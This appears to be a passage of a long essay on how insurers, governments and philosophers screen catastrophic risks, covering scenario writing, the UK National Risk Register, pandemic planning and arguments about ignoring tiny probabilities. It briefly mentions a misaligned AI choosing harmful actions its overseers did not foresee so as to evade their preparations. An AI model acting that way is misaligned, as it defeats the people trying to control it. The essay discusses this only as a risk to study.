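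These details let an insurer compare the contaminated area with the addresses on its policies. The Treasury asks for the cost of damaged property, interrupted business and injured workers. It tells insurers to assume they will pay medical expenses for every employee in the area, so they do not have to model each person's dose of radiation.

The Treasury does not ask how likely the attack is or what premium would cover it, which are harder questions. For an insurer that estimated its loss at $500 million, the average annual cost would be $500,000 if such an attack happened once in 1,000 years, and $5,000 if it happened once in 100,000. A detailed scenario can considerably narrow the range of losses, but it does very little to help the insurer choose between those two frequencies.

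### Separating scenario writers from underwriters

*Dark Speculation* proposes that specialists do this routinely for AI and estimate probabilities as well as losses. The paper divides catastrophes into those nobody has imagined, those imagined but not yet seen, and those that have already happened. Writing a scenario moves an event from the first group to the second. Underwriters, who normally set insurance premiums, can then estimate how often it would happen and what it would cost.

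The paper uses a standard insurance formula for the total loss up to time *t*:

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

Here N(t) is the number of catastrophes in *t* years, and each Z is the loss from one of them. In the simplest version, the chance of a catastrophe next year doesn't depend on how long ago the last one was. If catastrophes happen λ times a year on average and the average loss is ξ, the expected loss over *t* years is λ × ξ × *t*.

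An analyst who uses only past events estimates λ by dividing the number of catastrophes by the number of years on record. If there have been none, the estimate is zero, whether the record covers three years or three hundred. The paper calls this mistake the Lucretius problem, the writer Nassim Taleb's term for the belief that nothing can be worse than what has already happened.

*Dark Speculation* calculates how much expected loss an analyst misses by not writing scenarios. Suppose underwriters expect an imagined catastrophe once in 500 years, at a cost of $50 billion. Its expected loss is $100 million a year. If the analyst has a 30% chance of thinking of it without scenarios, their estimate will on average be $70 million a year too low. The general formula for the shortfall is (1 − π) × λ × ξ, where π is the chance that the analyst thinks of the event unaided, λ is its expected yearly frequency,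 and ξ is its cost.

But this shortfall is measured against the underwriters' estimate, which could be wrong. If the true frequency were once in 5,000 years, the expected loss would be $10 million a year. The underwriters' estimate would then be $90 million too high, while the estimate of an analyst who skipped the exercise would be only $20 million too high on average. The formula measures the benefit of writing scenarios only if the underwriters are reasonably accurate, and they get no feedback on their accuracy for catastrophes that have never happened.

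*Dark Speculation* guards against inflated fears mainly by keeping the scenario writers separate from the underwriters. An agency writes a story and sends it to the underwriters, who estimate its probability and cost. The agency then publishes the results and starts on another story. Writers who have just imagined an alarming event in detail are poorly placed to judge how likely it is. Independent underwriters can decide that a horrifying story has almost no chance of coming true. But if they are as anxious as the writers, their combined estimate could lead a regulator to ban or delay a technology without good reason. The paper models both cases but does not test how real underwriters behave.

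Scenarios can be useful even when the probability estimates are poor. In one of the paper's examples, a terrorist uses an AI system to find a nerve agent that is cheap to make. The terrorist makes five vials in a laboratory and leaves traces in 20 New York subway cars, which carry 5,000 people before the system shuts down. Somebody could intervene at several points. For instance, the AI company could watch for such requests, and security agencies could check laboratories for the ingredients. Some of these defences may be cheap enough to be worth having over a wide range of probabilities, which seems a better reason to write scenarios than the statistical one.

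Misaligned AI poses particular difficulties for the method. The paper acknowledges that such a system might avoid the harmful actions its overseers had prepared for and choose one they hadn't imagined. It suggests keeping some scenarios secret, though this would make it harder for researchers to share and criticise them.

The paper also leaves most of the screening problem unsolved. It recommends writing another scenario whenever the expected improvement in estimates, defences and future options is worth more than the cost. That rule could justify continuing forever, since people can always think of new kinds of catastrophe. Somebody still has to choose which scenarios to write first, before the underwriters have commented on them.

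### What insurers did about AI

Some insurers began to exclude AI from their policies in 2025. W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, drafted wording that excluded almost any use of AI from several kinds of business liability policy. In November the Financial Times reported that Berkley and two other large insurers, AIG and Great American, had asked American regulators for permission to use such exclusions, although AIG said it had no plans to use them. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, issued optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026.

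Other insurers did the opposite. In 2025 underwriters at Lloyd's started selling a policy developed by Armilla, a start-up that tests AI systems. The policy pays for certain losses if a customer's AI tool performs worse than it did when Armilla first assessed it. The German reinsurer Munich Re had offered similar guarantees since 2018. These policies cover one company's tool against a measured standard, so the risk is much more like that of a house fire.

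The insurers that wanted exclusions were concerned that thousands of companies may use the same AI model, so one fault, as with the dam, can produce thousands of claims at once. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could afford a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not an AI provider's error that caused as many as 10,000 losses at once.

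An AI exclusion is therefore evidence that an insurer finds the claims hard to price or to spread among customers. Most of these claims are ordinary ones, such as bad advice from a chatbot or a false statement about a competitor. The exclusions provide almost no evidence about whether an AI system could escape human control. Insurers also exclude nuclear war, even though nuclear weapons clearly work. Cover doesn't prove that a hazard is real either, since a London firm insured members of Heaven's Gate, an American sect, against abduction by aliens in 1996.

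### How the British government scores disasters

Governments cannot exclude a disaster from their responsibilities, but they have to choose which ones to plan for. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), published in July, is the public version of a classified assessment of the most serious risks to the country. It contains 87 separate risks and eight linked scenarios, according to the government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026).

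Officials describe each risk by its reasonable worst case, the worst version they consider plausible after discarding highly unlikely ones. For river flooding, this is a two-week flood in a large urban area that cuts off electricity and telecommunications for several weeks. Experts from universities, industry and charities then review the scenarios and scores.

Each scenario gets a likelihood score from 1 to 5. For accidents and natural events, the score depends on the chance that the scenario happens within five years. For attacks, the period is two years because attackers' intentions and abilities change faster. An attack and an accident with the same score can therefore have quite different chances of happening in a given year.

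| Score | Chance within the period | Annual chance, accidents and natural events | Annual chance, attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | below 0.2% | below 1 in 2,500 | below 1 in 1,000 |
| 2 | 0.2% to 1% | 1 in 2,500 to 1 in 500 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 200 |
| 3 | 1% to 5% | 1 in 500 to about 1 in 100 | 1 in 200 to about 1 in 40 |
| 4 | 5% to 25% | about 1 in 100 to 1 in 18 | about 1 in 40 to 1 in 7 |
| 5 | above 25% | above 1 in 18 | above 1 in 7 |

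Officials also score the impact from 1 to 5. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023), which describes an earlier edition, lists seven kinds of harm, including deaths and injuries, economic damage and disruption to essential services. The score mostly reflects harm within Britain, even if the disaster starts abroad. Officials rate their confidence in each score, and the chart in the register shows the uncertainty as lines around each point. The reactor screening methods rarely recorded uncertainty in a comparable way.

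These scales work well for comparing floods with power cuts, but they cannot distinguish between the most extreme hazards. The lowest likelihood score, 1, covers even the most improbable events. An asteroid more than 5 kilometres wide has about a 1-in-4-million chance of hitting the Earth within five years, and it would get the same score as an event 8,000 times as likely. The top impact score also has no upper limit. The 2026 register gives it to a loss of drinking water, so the end of civilisation could not score any higher.

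Officials exclude improbable disasters when they choose the reasonable worst case and discard its "highly unlikely" variations, not when they score likelihood, since even the rarest event gets a 1. They publish no number for how unlikely "highly unlikely" is. Readers can check whether a flood deserves a likelihood score of 3 or 4, but they cannot easily find out which floods the officials rejected.

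Leaving a disaster out of the register is also less serious than it looks. The Cabinet Office says the assessment behind the register aims for a representative selection of risks, rather than a complete list, to help planners prepare for consequences that many disasters share. For example, a hospital needs a generator whether a storm or a cyber attack cuts off its power. On this reasoning, planners can omit a hazard without denying that it exists, as long as preparations for something else would also work against it.

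### Slow risks and distant ones

The register covers only acute risks, which are sudden events that need an emergency response. The UK government calls long-term problems such as climate change and antibiotic resistance chronic risks, and in July 2025 it published a separate study of 26 of them, the *Chronic Risks Analysis*. The *Chronic Risks Analysis* describes current evidence and possible futures, and traces how each problem could make others worse. It does not give the risks probabilities, because they are already happening and affect many parts of society at once.

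Some hazards fit neither category well. One example is climate tipping points, thresholds beyond which part of the climate system changes abruptly or irreversibly. An MP asked how the government had considered them. In a written reply, *Climate Change*, Cabinet Office minister Jarvis (2025) explained that the register focuses on discrete events likely to occur within two to five years. It treats climate change as something that makes floods, wildfires and other acute risks more frequent or severe. But a tipping point could be a sudden disaster that is most likely to happen decades from now, which is outside the register's period and not much like the gradual harm that the chronic category describes.

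AI loss of control has the same problem. Another question, in February 2026, was whether the next register would include it. Jarvis (2026) did not say in his reply, *Artificial Intelligence*, but he wrote that the 2025 register mentioned AI as a chronic risk and that the science and technology department keeps its own AI risk register, which does include loss-of-control scenarios.

The next edition added seven risks, including cyber attacks on water and police systems, failures of digital services and interference in the democratic process (Defence Online, 2026). The government removed disruption to Russian gas supplies because Britain no longer depends on them. None of the additions the government describes is an AI system escaping control. AI appears in the guide mainly as something that makes other risks worse, for example by making cyber attacks faster and easier to launch. The guide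 also lists AI as a chronic risk, and departments must show how chronic risks affect each acute risk they are responsible for.

The AI entry in the *Chronic Risks Analysis* covers biased decisions, fraud, disinformation, unemployment, cyber attacks and the design of biological weapons. It mentions that AI may advance faster than safety measures but has no scenario in which an AI system acts against its developers' intentions. The government's science office looked further ahead in July 2026, when it set out five possible futures for AI up to 2030. In the most dramatic, rapid progress brings strong economic growth, widespread job losses and "severe risks", according to the Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026).

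AI loss of control is therefore missing from the published descriptions of acute and chronic risks, although a government department considers it serious enough to track. Anyone who used the National Risk Register to choose research topics would miss that risk. The register's changes also closely follow recent events. The new entry on digital failure came after a worldwide IT outage in July 2024, and officials revised the entry on power cuts after the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal. Learning from accidents is sensible, but it won't produce an entry for a disaster that has no earlier accidents.

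### The wrong pandemic

Pandemics had been near the top of Britain's list of national risks for years before Covid-19, but the official inquiry into the pandemic reported in July 2024 that the country had prepared for the wrong one. The government's 2019 assessment included a scenario for pandemic influenza in which half the population fell ill and as many as 820,000 people died. Its scenario for a new infectious disease was a much smaller outbreak, with at most a few hundred deaths. Neither scenario described a new non-influenza virus that could spread as widely as pandemic influenza.

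By the end of 2023 about 230,000 people in Britain had died with Covid-19 on their death certificates, far fewer than in the influenza scenario, so the planners had not underestimated how bad a pandemic could be. The inquiry found that they had relied too heavily on a single scenario and had planned mostly to cope with its consequences, with too little attention to stopping the disease from spreading. As a result, Britain lacked the capacity for mass testing, contact tracing and quarantine when it needed them.

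The government had some warning of this gap. In 2016 health officials held an exercise about an outbreak of MERS, a disease caused by another coronavirus, and identified the need for plans on quarantine and contact tracing. As at Fukushima, planners had included the hazard but prepared for the wrong version of it.

The inquiry recommended replacing single worst cases with a wider range of scenarios, and considering how to prevent a disaster as well as endure it. The government has partly done this for disease. The Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026) says the old pandemic scenario was based on influenza and that planning now covers all five routes by which diseases spread. UKHSA, the government's health security agency, published its own set of scenarios in June 2026, including a pandemic caused by a new coronavirus.

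The 2026 register also has a scenario for "disease X", an unknown pathogen that makes up to half the population ill. Officials give it a 5% to 25% chance within five years. According to the guide, the true share infected could be higher or lower. That caution is useful, but the larger problem is which preparations a scenario leads planners to make. Raising the death toll in the old influenza scenario to 2 million would have encouraged planners to order more of the same supplies. A milder scenario with a containable disease might have led them to build a testing system. When a government can plan for only a few scenarios, it may gain more from ones that require different preparations than from the most severe one.

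## Whether it is rational to ignore very small probabilities

Regulators and planners cannot analyse everything, so they have a practical reason to ignore unlikely events. Some philosophers go further and argue that even a person with unlimited time could rationally treat a very small probability as zero. Their critics reply that anyone who does this will make plainly bad choices. Much of that criticism is about perfectly rational people rather than the people who run research councils, so a sound objection may still not count against a rule for choosing what to study.

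### The case for ignoring them

The idea began with a gambling puzzle, the St Petersburg game. Somebody flips a fair coin until it lands heads. The player wins $2 if that happens on the first flip, $4 if it happens on the second, $8 on the third and so on, with the prize doubling each time. The expected value of the game is

½ × $2 + ¼ × $4 + ⅛ × $8 + … = $1 + $1 + $1 + …

and this sum has no limit. Somebody who always chose the option with the highest expected value would therefore pay any price for a single game. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* points out, the player has a 75% chance of winning $4 or less.

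One well-known answer is that extra money matters less to people the more they have. This lowers the value of the largest prizes, but the puzzle returns if the prizes grow fast enough to make up for it. The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli, who posed the first version of the puzzle in 1713, thought instead that cases with a very small probability "must be neglected and counted for nulls" (translation quoted in Kosonen 2022, *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*).

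The French naturalist Buffon developed this idea in 1777, calling very improbable events "morally impossible". According to *Moral Impossibility in the Petersburg Paradox* (2010), "moral" could then refer to what people believed rather than what they could establish by exact reasoning. Buffon observed that a healthy man of 56 does not worry about dying within the next 24 hours, although the chance is about 1 in 10,000 according to mortality tables. He concluded that people may disregard any event with that probability or less. Other writers have chosen different cutoffs. The last column of the table shows roughly what the St Petersburg game is worth to somebody who ignores every prize with a probability below the cutoff.

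| Author | Cutoff | Where the number comes from | Value of the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffon | 1 in 10,000 | Chance that a man of 56 dies within a day | $13 |
| Condorcet | 1 in 144,768 | Difference between a man's daily chance of dying at 47 and at 37 | $17 |
| Monton | about 1 in 2 quadrillion | Chance of about 50 tails in a row | $50 |

Monton's cutoff is 200 billion times smaller than Buffon's, but using it raises the value of the game only from $13 to $50. Almost any cutoff solves the gambling puzzle, but the choice of cutoff matters much more for screening hazards. The chance that an asteroid more than 5 kilometres wide hits the Earth in a given year is 5 in 100 million, which is far below Buffon's cutoff but 100 million times Monton's.

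Buffon's argument also shows only that people ignore a 1-in-10,000 chance of death, not that they should. The same man's daily risk adds up to about 3.5% over a year, and he might sensibly buy life insurance against it.

Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, argues that in some situations, people who maximise expected value will very probably end up poor and close to death for no good reason. He concludes that they should count very small probabilities as zero, however much is at stake. He also thinks each person may choose their own cutoff. Kosonen finds this reasonable for private choices but less so in ethics. Personal cutoffs are awkward for a research council, which spends public money on behalf of people whose cutoffs differ.

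Nicholas Smith, another philosopher, defends a weaker view. Decision theorists already accept that people should ignore zero-probability outcomes. Smith argues that no such rule can demand infinite precision, so for any given decision there must be some small positive probability below which people may also ignore outcomes. The limit can change from one decision to the next, because a single fixed limit could let someone ignore half a million separate one-in-a-million events.

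The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Smith permits people to ignore small probabilities but does not require them to. Somebody who chooses not to ignore them can still pay a fortune to play the St Petersburg game. His argument is also little help in screening, because it gives no reason to think that the limit below which probabilities may be ignored is anywhere near one in a million. When a decision has finitely many possible outcomes, the limit could be lower than the probability of any of them.

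The most ordinary defence of a cutoff is that analysis takes time and money. Lundgren and Stefánsson discuss two versions. Mumpower argued in 1986 that if very small risks cost much more to remove than larger ones, ignoring them may lead to the same decisions as a full cost-benefit analysis. Adler suggested in 2007 that savings in analysis might justify some cutoff, though he added that nobody had yet justified a particular one. This defence works well for hazards with good statistics, because an analyst can look up the probability, but it works badly for speculative catastrophes. An analyst cannot know that one falls below the cutoff without estimating its probability, which is usually the hardest part of the analysis.

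### Four ways to draw the line

In 2002 the philosopher Martin Peterson compared four ways of deciding which risks are *de minimis*, or small enough to ignore, and Lundgren and Stefánsson review his arguments. The simplest way is to pick a fixed number. Peterson objects that any number is arbitrary, since nobody can explain why people should ignore a lifetime risk of 1 in a million but not one that is a thousandth of a per cent higher. This objection is fair against a theory of rational choice but weak against a practical rule, because speed limits are arbitrary in the same way and still prevent accidents.

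Another approach is to ignore a risk if scientists could never establish whether the harm had happened. The trouble is that this depends on how common the harm already is. Imagine three chemicals, each of which adds 0.5 percentage points to the chance of death among 1,000 people:

- The first raises it from almost zero to 0.5%, so doctors can identify the five victims.
- The second raises it from 1% to 1.5%. Scientists can tell that about five of the 15 deaths are due to the chemical, but not which five.
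- The third raises it from 10% to 10.5%, as in Hansson's lung cancer example, and the extra deaths disappear among chance variations.

All three chemicals are equally dangerous, but only the third would count as negligible. As a screen for catastrophes, the test would have the opposite fault of excluding almost no large disaster, however improbable, because everyone would notice a nuclear war or an asteroid impact.

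A third approach is to ignore a human-made risk if it is no more likely than the same kind of harm from natural causes. Peterson points out that some natural risks are serious, such as radon, a radioactive gas that seeps out of the ground. A government using this test could ignore pandemics caused by laboratory accidents as long as natural pandemics were at least as likely. The test can't be applied to nuclear war, which has no natural counterpart.

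Peterson prefers a vague threshold. Some risks are clearly negligible and others clearly are not, and people can classify both kinds without agreeing on an exact boundary. He says nobody seems to doubt that a lifetime risk of 1 in a trillion is negligible, while 1 in a million is open to dispute. Vagueness explains why people have failed to agree on 1 in a million, but it doesn't settle whether that risk is negligible.

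Lundgren and Stefánsson argue that even a vague threshold for ignoring small probabilities must depend on how many people are exposed. A lifetime risk of 1 in 10,000 may seem negligible in a population of 100, where the expected number of deaths is 0.01. But if the world had 10²⁰ inhabitants, a risk of 1 in a trillion to each would mean 100 million expected deaths.

### Whose deaths to count

If the cutoff depends on the number of people exposed, somebody has to decide which people to count. A small town that counts only its own residents would dismiss a chemical with a one-in-a-million chance of killing each of them. If all 8 billion people lived in such towns, about 8,000 would die, and the probability that nobody died would have more than 3,000 zeros after the decimal point. Lundgren and Stefánsson think a rule for ignoring small risks should never lead people to ignore even one certain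 death, but this rule would lead the towns to ignore thousands of deaths.

Counting everyone, now and in future, avoids this but requires forecasts that no regulator can make, which defeats the cutoff's purpose of saving work. Letting officials choose between the two approaches is no better, because the risk from the same chemical would be negligible to a town council and unacceptable to a national government.

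Monton and Nicholas Smith face a related problem. The philosopher Yoaav Isaacs showed that someone who follows Smith's view, together with another principle that Smith accepts, will sometimes take an enormous risk for a tiny reward. Monton and Smith reply that people should evaluate similar choices together. This is sensible, but it again raises the question of which choices to include.

A catastrophe that would strike everyone at once, such as a large asteroid impact, is slightly different, because dividing the world into towns does not make it any less likely. The difficulty returns when a government ignores many hazards. If it ignores 10,000 independent hazards, each with an annual chance of 1 in a million, the chance that at least one happens is about 1% a year, or 63% over a century. The government could instead limit the combined chance of everything it ignores, for example to 1 in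 1,000 a year. It would then need to know how many hazards it was ignoring, which is hard when people can always imagine more. Even a rough count would still be better than judging each hazard as if it were the only one.

### When a cutoff hides the better option

Lundgren and Stefánsson have another objection to rules that let people ignore small risks completely. Suppose an analyst must rank two playground paints only by their effects on health. Paint A is harmless, and so is Paint B, except that it can cause cancer in children with a very rare condition. The numbers in the table show only which results are better, and no child with the condition visits the playground in the first two states.

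| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3: a child with the condition visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paint A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Paint B | 1 | 1 | −1 |

Paint A is at least as good as paint B in every state and better in one. Philosophers call this statewise dominance, and most would consider choosing B a clear mistake. But if the chance of State 3 is below the cutoff, an analyst who ignores it will rank the paints as equal. If they cost the same, the analyst may pass up a free way to prevent cancer. Barrington (2022) similarly notes in *Deontological decision theory* that people who treat the probability of an event as zero will not bet on it, however good the odds.

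The obvious repair is to use small probabilities to break ties, so the analyst would choose paint A. Kosonen shows that this can still go wrong if people ignore unlikely prizes. In her example the cutoff is 3%, and the options pay as follows:

| | State 1 (49%) | State 2 (1%) | State 3 (1%) | State 4 (49%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | $10 | $10 | $100 | $0 |
| Option B | $10 | $100 | $100 | $0 |

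Option B is clearly better, because it pays $90 more in State 2 and the same in the other states. But the chance of winning $100 is only 1% with option A and 2% with option B, so a person using the cutoff ignores that prize in both and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 100%. Option A's 50% chance of $10 becomes 50/99, which is worth about $5.05. Option B's 49% chance of $10 becomes 49/98, which is worth $5.00. The person chooses A without needing a tie-break. Raising a prize from $10 to $100 made option B look worse, because the larger prize was too unlikely to count.

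People can instead ignore unlikely states of the world. Some versions of this avoid the mistake but produce others. Suppose someone ignores states with a chance below 2% and compares options two at a time. A machine picks a number from 1 to 100 at random. Option A pays $1,000 if the number is 1 or 2. Option B always pays $10. Option C pays $1,000 if the number is 1, and $1 otherwise. The person prefers A to B, because a 2% chance of $1,000 is just large enough to count. They prefer B to C, because a 1% chance is not. But they also prefer C to A, so whichever option they choose, they prefer another. A and C pay the same if the number is 1 and different amounts if it is 2, so in this comparison these are separate states with a chance of 1% each. The person ignores both states and prefers C because it pays $1 more than A for the other 98 numbers.

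### Splitting a risk until it disappears

The choice between A and C goes wrong because it splits a 2% chance into two chances of 1%. A real hazard can be split the same way. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2023), in *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis Principle?*, discuss an example by Martin Smith, a philosopher who hopes to rescue the idea of negligible risk. A house has a 1-in-10,000 chance of containing asbestos, divided equally between two types. If the cutoff is 1 in 15,000, an owner who wants to drill into a wall has to consider asbestos. But each type has only a 1-in-20,000 chance, so an owner who lists them separately may ignore both.

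A rule that ignores every outcome below some probability will ignore all outcomes if they are described in enough detail. For example, a pack of 52 cards has about 8 × 10⁶⁷ possible orders, so the probability of each order is below any cutoff in use, even though every shuffle produces one of them.

Kosonen suggests treating two outcomes as the same if the person deciding has no preference between them. This would solve the asbestos problem if the two types were equally harmful, but it does not work when every outcome has a slightly different value. For example, any exact death toll from a pandemic, such as 3,418,206, is extremely unlikely.

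Kosonen also considers versions of the view that use the chance of getting at least a certain amount. These are much better for screening, because the chance that a pandemic kills a million people or more stays the same however finely an analyst divides the death tolls. An analyst can still make the hazard look smaller by considering one family of viruses at a time, so a screening rule also has to specify which causes to group together. It helps to settle the grouping before anyone knows the result, since people who want a hazard studied have an interest in grouping widely and people who want to dismiss it have an interest in splitting.

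### Money pumps

A money pump is a series of offers that leads someone to pay for something they could have kept for free. Philosophers use money pumps to test whether a set of preferences is consistent. Kosonen describes several that work against people who ignore small probabilities.

The most important one exploits a violation of the independence axiom, one of the standard assumptions behind expected value. According to this axiom, if you prefer one prize to another, you should also prefer a 1% chance of the first to a 1% chance of the second. The argument works with any cutoff, but the numbers are easier to follow with a cutoff of 1%:

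1. A gambler has a free ticket with a 1.5% chance of winning $100. She knows that if she wins, the organiser will let her swap the $100 for a 50% chance of $1,000.
2. She would accept the swap, because a 50% chance of $1,000 has an expected value of $500.
3. Her ticket therefore amounts to a 0.75% chance of $1,000. This is below her cutoff, so she considers the ticket worthless.
4. For $1, the organiser offers to replace it with a ticket that has the same 1.5% chance of $100 but no swap. She values that at $1.50 and buys it.

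She has wasted $1, because she could have refused the swap and kept the free ticket. Somebody who counted small probabilities would have kept it, since the chance of $1,000 makes it worth $7.50.

The gambler could protect herself by deciding in advance to refuse the swap and sticking to that decision. But Kosonen shows that this policy has terrible results in other cases. Suppose there is a 2% chance that someone will offer her a gamble with a 49% chance of a dreadful injury and a 51% chance of winning $1. She would refuse it if the offer came. Beforehand, though, the chance of the injury is 0.98%, which she ignores, while the chance of the dollar is 1.02%, which she counts. She would therefore commit in advance to accepting the gamble, however bad the injury. Kosonen examines several other policies for handling a series of choices and finds none that solves the problem plausibly.

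In a second money pump, someone pays a fixed sum to raise a probability from just below the cutoff to just above it. Kosonen considers this less worrying, because the buyer does get a slightly better chance for the money. A defender of the cutoff could also reply that it is vague, so no tiny increase is certain to cross it.

Money pumps are relevant to policy even though nobody offers governments these bets, because governments make decisions in stages. A health ministry might decline to plan for an outbreak because the chance that one starts and becomes a disaster is below its cutoff. If an outbreak then started, the chance of disaster would be large and the ministry would wish it had prepared, as it could have predicted. The lesson for the ministry is only to consider what it will want at the next stage.

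### Requiring strong knowledge

Two proposals keep the idea of a negligible risk but change the test for it. In 2021 the risk researchers Aven and Seif argued that people should ignore a risk only if its probability is low and they have strong knowledge to support that estimate. Lundgren and Stefánsson use two coins to show how the same probability can rest on stronger or weaker knowledge. If you know that a coin is fair, you give heads a probability of 50%. If you know only that a coin has either two heads or two tails, you also give heads 50%, but with much less confidence.

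Their 2020 paper already contains a reply to rules of this kind. Any cutoff that applies when knowledge is strong will have the same problems at that level. Even if the analyst choosing a paint were completely certain of the tiny risk, paint A would still be better. Strong knowledge also does not settle whether to count one town or the whole world.

The requirement would still prevent some of the worst practical mistakes. The operator of Fukushima, whose own engineers had warned it, could hardly have claimed strong knowledge that the risk of large tsunamis was negligible. The requirement is less useful for screening speculative catastrophes, because knowledge about these is nearly always weak. A funder could ignore almost none of them and would still have too many to study.

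### Ignoring what would be abnormal

Martin Smith changes the test more radically by replacing probability with abnormality. He calls an outcome abnormal if it would need a special explanation. If a bus journey that normally takes 20 minutes takes an hour, something must have happened, such as a breakdown or roadworks. But if your opponent at poker is dealt a better hand than yours, that needs no special explanation. Smith calls risk measured this way "normic risk".

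In his theory, people may ignore outcomes that are abnormal enough and use ordinary probabilities for the rest. This deals with the asbestos example. The probability of finding either type is the sum of two probabilities, but finding either type is exactly as abnormal as finding the less abnormal of the two. So if asbestos in general is too normal to ignore, at least one type must be as well.

The theory also gives a plausible answer about lotteries. Most people would drive to a pharmacy to buy painkillers for a friend, despite a tiny chance of killing a pedestrian. But they would not enter an innocent person in a lottery where one ticket means execution, even if it had so many tickets that death was less likely than on the drive. A fatal crash would need a special explanation, while the draw of a particular ticket would not. Smith's theory can therefore allow people to ignore the risk of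 the crash but not the risk of the lottery.

Lundgren and Stefánsson raise three objections. First, the paint example still works if the child's condition is abnormal as well as rare. Second, under the theory, people may ignore harms that are cheap to prevent. Addison's disease and an underactive thyroid are abnormal and can kill, but doctors can treat both cheaply. Third, the most abnormal version of a hazard is often the most dangerous. Extreme levels of radon are both more abnormal and more harmful than ordinary ones, so someone applying the theory might pay attention to moderate levels and ignore the deadly ones.

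Smith answers each of them in *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*. One possible response to the paint example is to accept that an analyst may treat the paints as equal. Another is to break ties with ordinary expected value, which guarantees that nobody chooses a dominated option. This tie-break works, unlike the one in Kosonen's example, because Smith ignores the same states of the world for every option.

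He replies to the medical examples that abnormality depends on the evidence. Somebody with no symptoms and no known tick bite can reasonably ignore Lyme disease when booking a holiday. A rash would change this, because it would need an explanation if the person did not have the disease. Whether you can ignore radon also depends on the evidence. If you know only that building materials usually emit very little, a sample that emits a lot needs no special explanation, so you cannot ignore the possibility that yours do. You might be able to ignore it after a thorough test had found nothing.

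Smith also denies that people must always consider the most extreme outcomes. He imagines choosing between two grocery shops when the route to one passes some diplomatic buildings. Driving that way slightly raises the chance of hitting an envoy's car, wrecking urgent negotiations and starting a nuclear war. If shoppers included this risk in their calculations, it could outweigh the shops' prices and the length of the drive, which seems absurd.

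These replies are good, and the tie-break is an improvement. But Smith acknowledges another problem, which he leaves open. Suppose 20 carefully tested supports hold up a damaged roof, and the roof will collapse if any of them fails. If each has an independent 3% chance of failing, the chance of a collapse is about 46%. The failure of any one support would need a special explanation, and a collapse is no more abnormal than that failure. Someone living under the roof might therefore be allowed to ignore an almost even chance that it will collapse.

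This is a serious weakness in a test for catastrophes, because many catastrophes have the same structure. A major accident at any one well-run reactor would need a special explanation, but an accident somewhere may be quite likely when many reactors run for many decades. Smith's theory could be right about the shopper and still be dangerous for a government, which has to add up risks across a whole country.

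### Rules of thumb for busy people

A person can reject probability cutoffs as a theory of rational choice and still use one to save time. The arbitrariness of the cutoff is then not much of an objection, and neither are Kosonen's more intricate examples, in which a cutoff leads to circular preferences or makes a better prize look worse. Any simple rule will sometimes give the wrong answer, and a research funder can accept that if the errors are small and the rule saves enough work.

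The problems of counting and splitting are more serious in practice than in theory. An ideal reasoner could consider every town and every description of a hazard at once, but real officials work in separate departments, and people with an interest in the result describe the hazards to them. A rule of thumb must therefore specify the population, the period, the amount of harm and the causes to be grouped together. Lundgren and Stefánsson doubt that a cutoff can help ordinary decision-makers at all, since a proper one would require them to know too much. That seems too strong, because no method of choosing hazards guarantees a good result for the whole world over all time. A cutoff should instead be compared with the other methods a funder could use.

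The paint example also matters in practice, because a very small risk may be very cheap to reduce. An official can therefore look for cheap precautions before applying the cutoff. For a research screen, the precaution is a study, and some studies cost little more than one person's salary for a few months. A funder who looks only at a hazard's probability will reject these studies along with the expensive ones.

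## Small probabilities with enormous stakes

A funder who ranks hazards by expected value, the probability of a disaster multiplied by its size, can avoid rejecting cheap studies of unlikely disasters. This works well for floods and factory accidents. It fails for proposed hazards with enormous stakes, because the stakes have no upper limit. A hazard with any probability above zero can rank first if its stakes are large enough.

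The largest figures come from counting the future lives that human extinction would prevent. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, quotes an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that an interstellar civilisation could support the equivalent of at least 10⁵² human lives in digital form. Suppose someone claims that a certain radio signal would cause an unknown force to destroy humanity, and this future with it. An analyst who finds the claim ridiculous gives it a 1 in 10³⁰ chance per year and compares it with two real hazards.

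| Hazard | Chance per year | Lives lost | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe flood | 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 10 lives |
| Asteroid more than 5 km wide, if it killed everyone | 5 in 100 million | 8 billion | 400 lives |
| Radio signal | 1 in 10³⁰ | 10⁵² | 10²² lives |

The invented hazard ranks first by a huge margin. If the analyst also counts the future lives that the asteroid would prevent, the asteroid ranks first, but only until somebody invents a hazard that threatens 10¹⁰⁰ lives. The ranking therefore depends mostly on how many lives people are willing to claim a hazard threatens.

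### Pascal's mugging

Philosophers call such cases Pascalian, after Blaise Pascal, the 17th-century mathematician who argued that even a small chance of eternal happiness makes it worth believing in God. One familiar reply is that some other god might reward unbelief, so that the infinite rewards cancel out. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Pascal's Mugging*, a blog post, described a version with finite stakes. A stranger demands $5 and threatens otherwise to use magic powers to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows stand for repeated operations:

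- 3↑↑3 is 3²⁷, or about 7.6 trillion.
- 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of 7.6 trillion threes, each the exponent of the one below it.
- 3↑↑↑↑3 is far larger again.

Yudkowsky was concerned with a formal version of Occam's razor, the principle that simpler explanations are more likely. In this version, each extra binary digit in the computer program needed to describe a hypothesis halves its probability, so a thousand extra digits divide it by about 10³⁰¹. But a short program can describe 3↑↑↑↑3, so the number of victims can grow much faster than the probability falls. Opposite possibilities, such as a stranger who kills people only if he does get the $5, would remove the problem only if they cancelled out the threat exactly, since even a minute difference would leave an enormous total. Yudkowsky feared that an AI built to calculate this way would let such threats override everything else, and he offered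 no solution.

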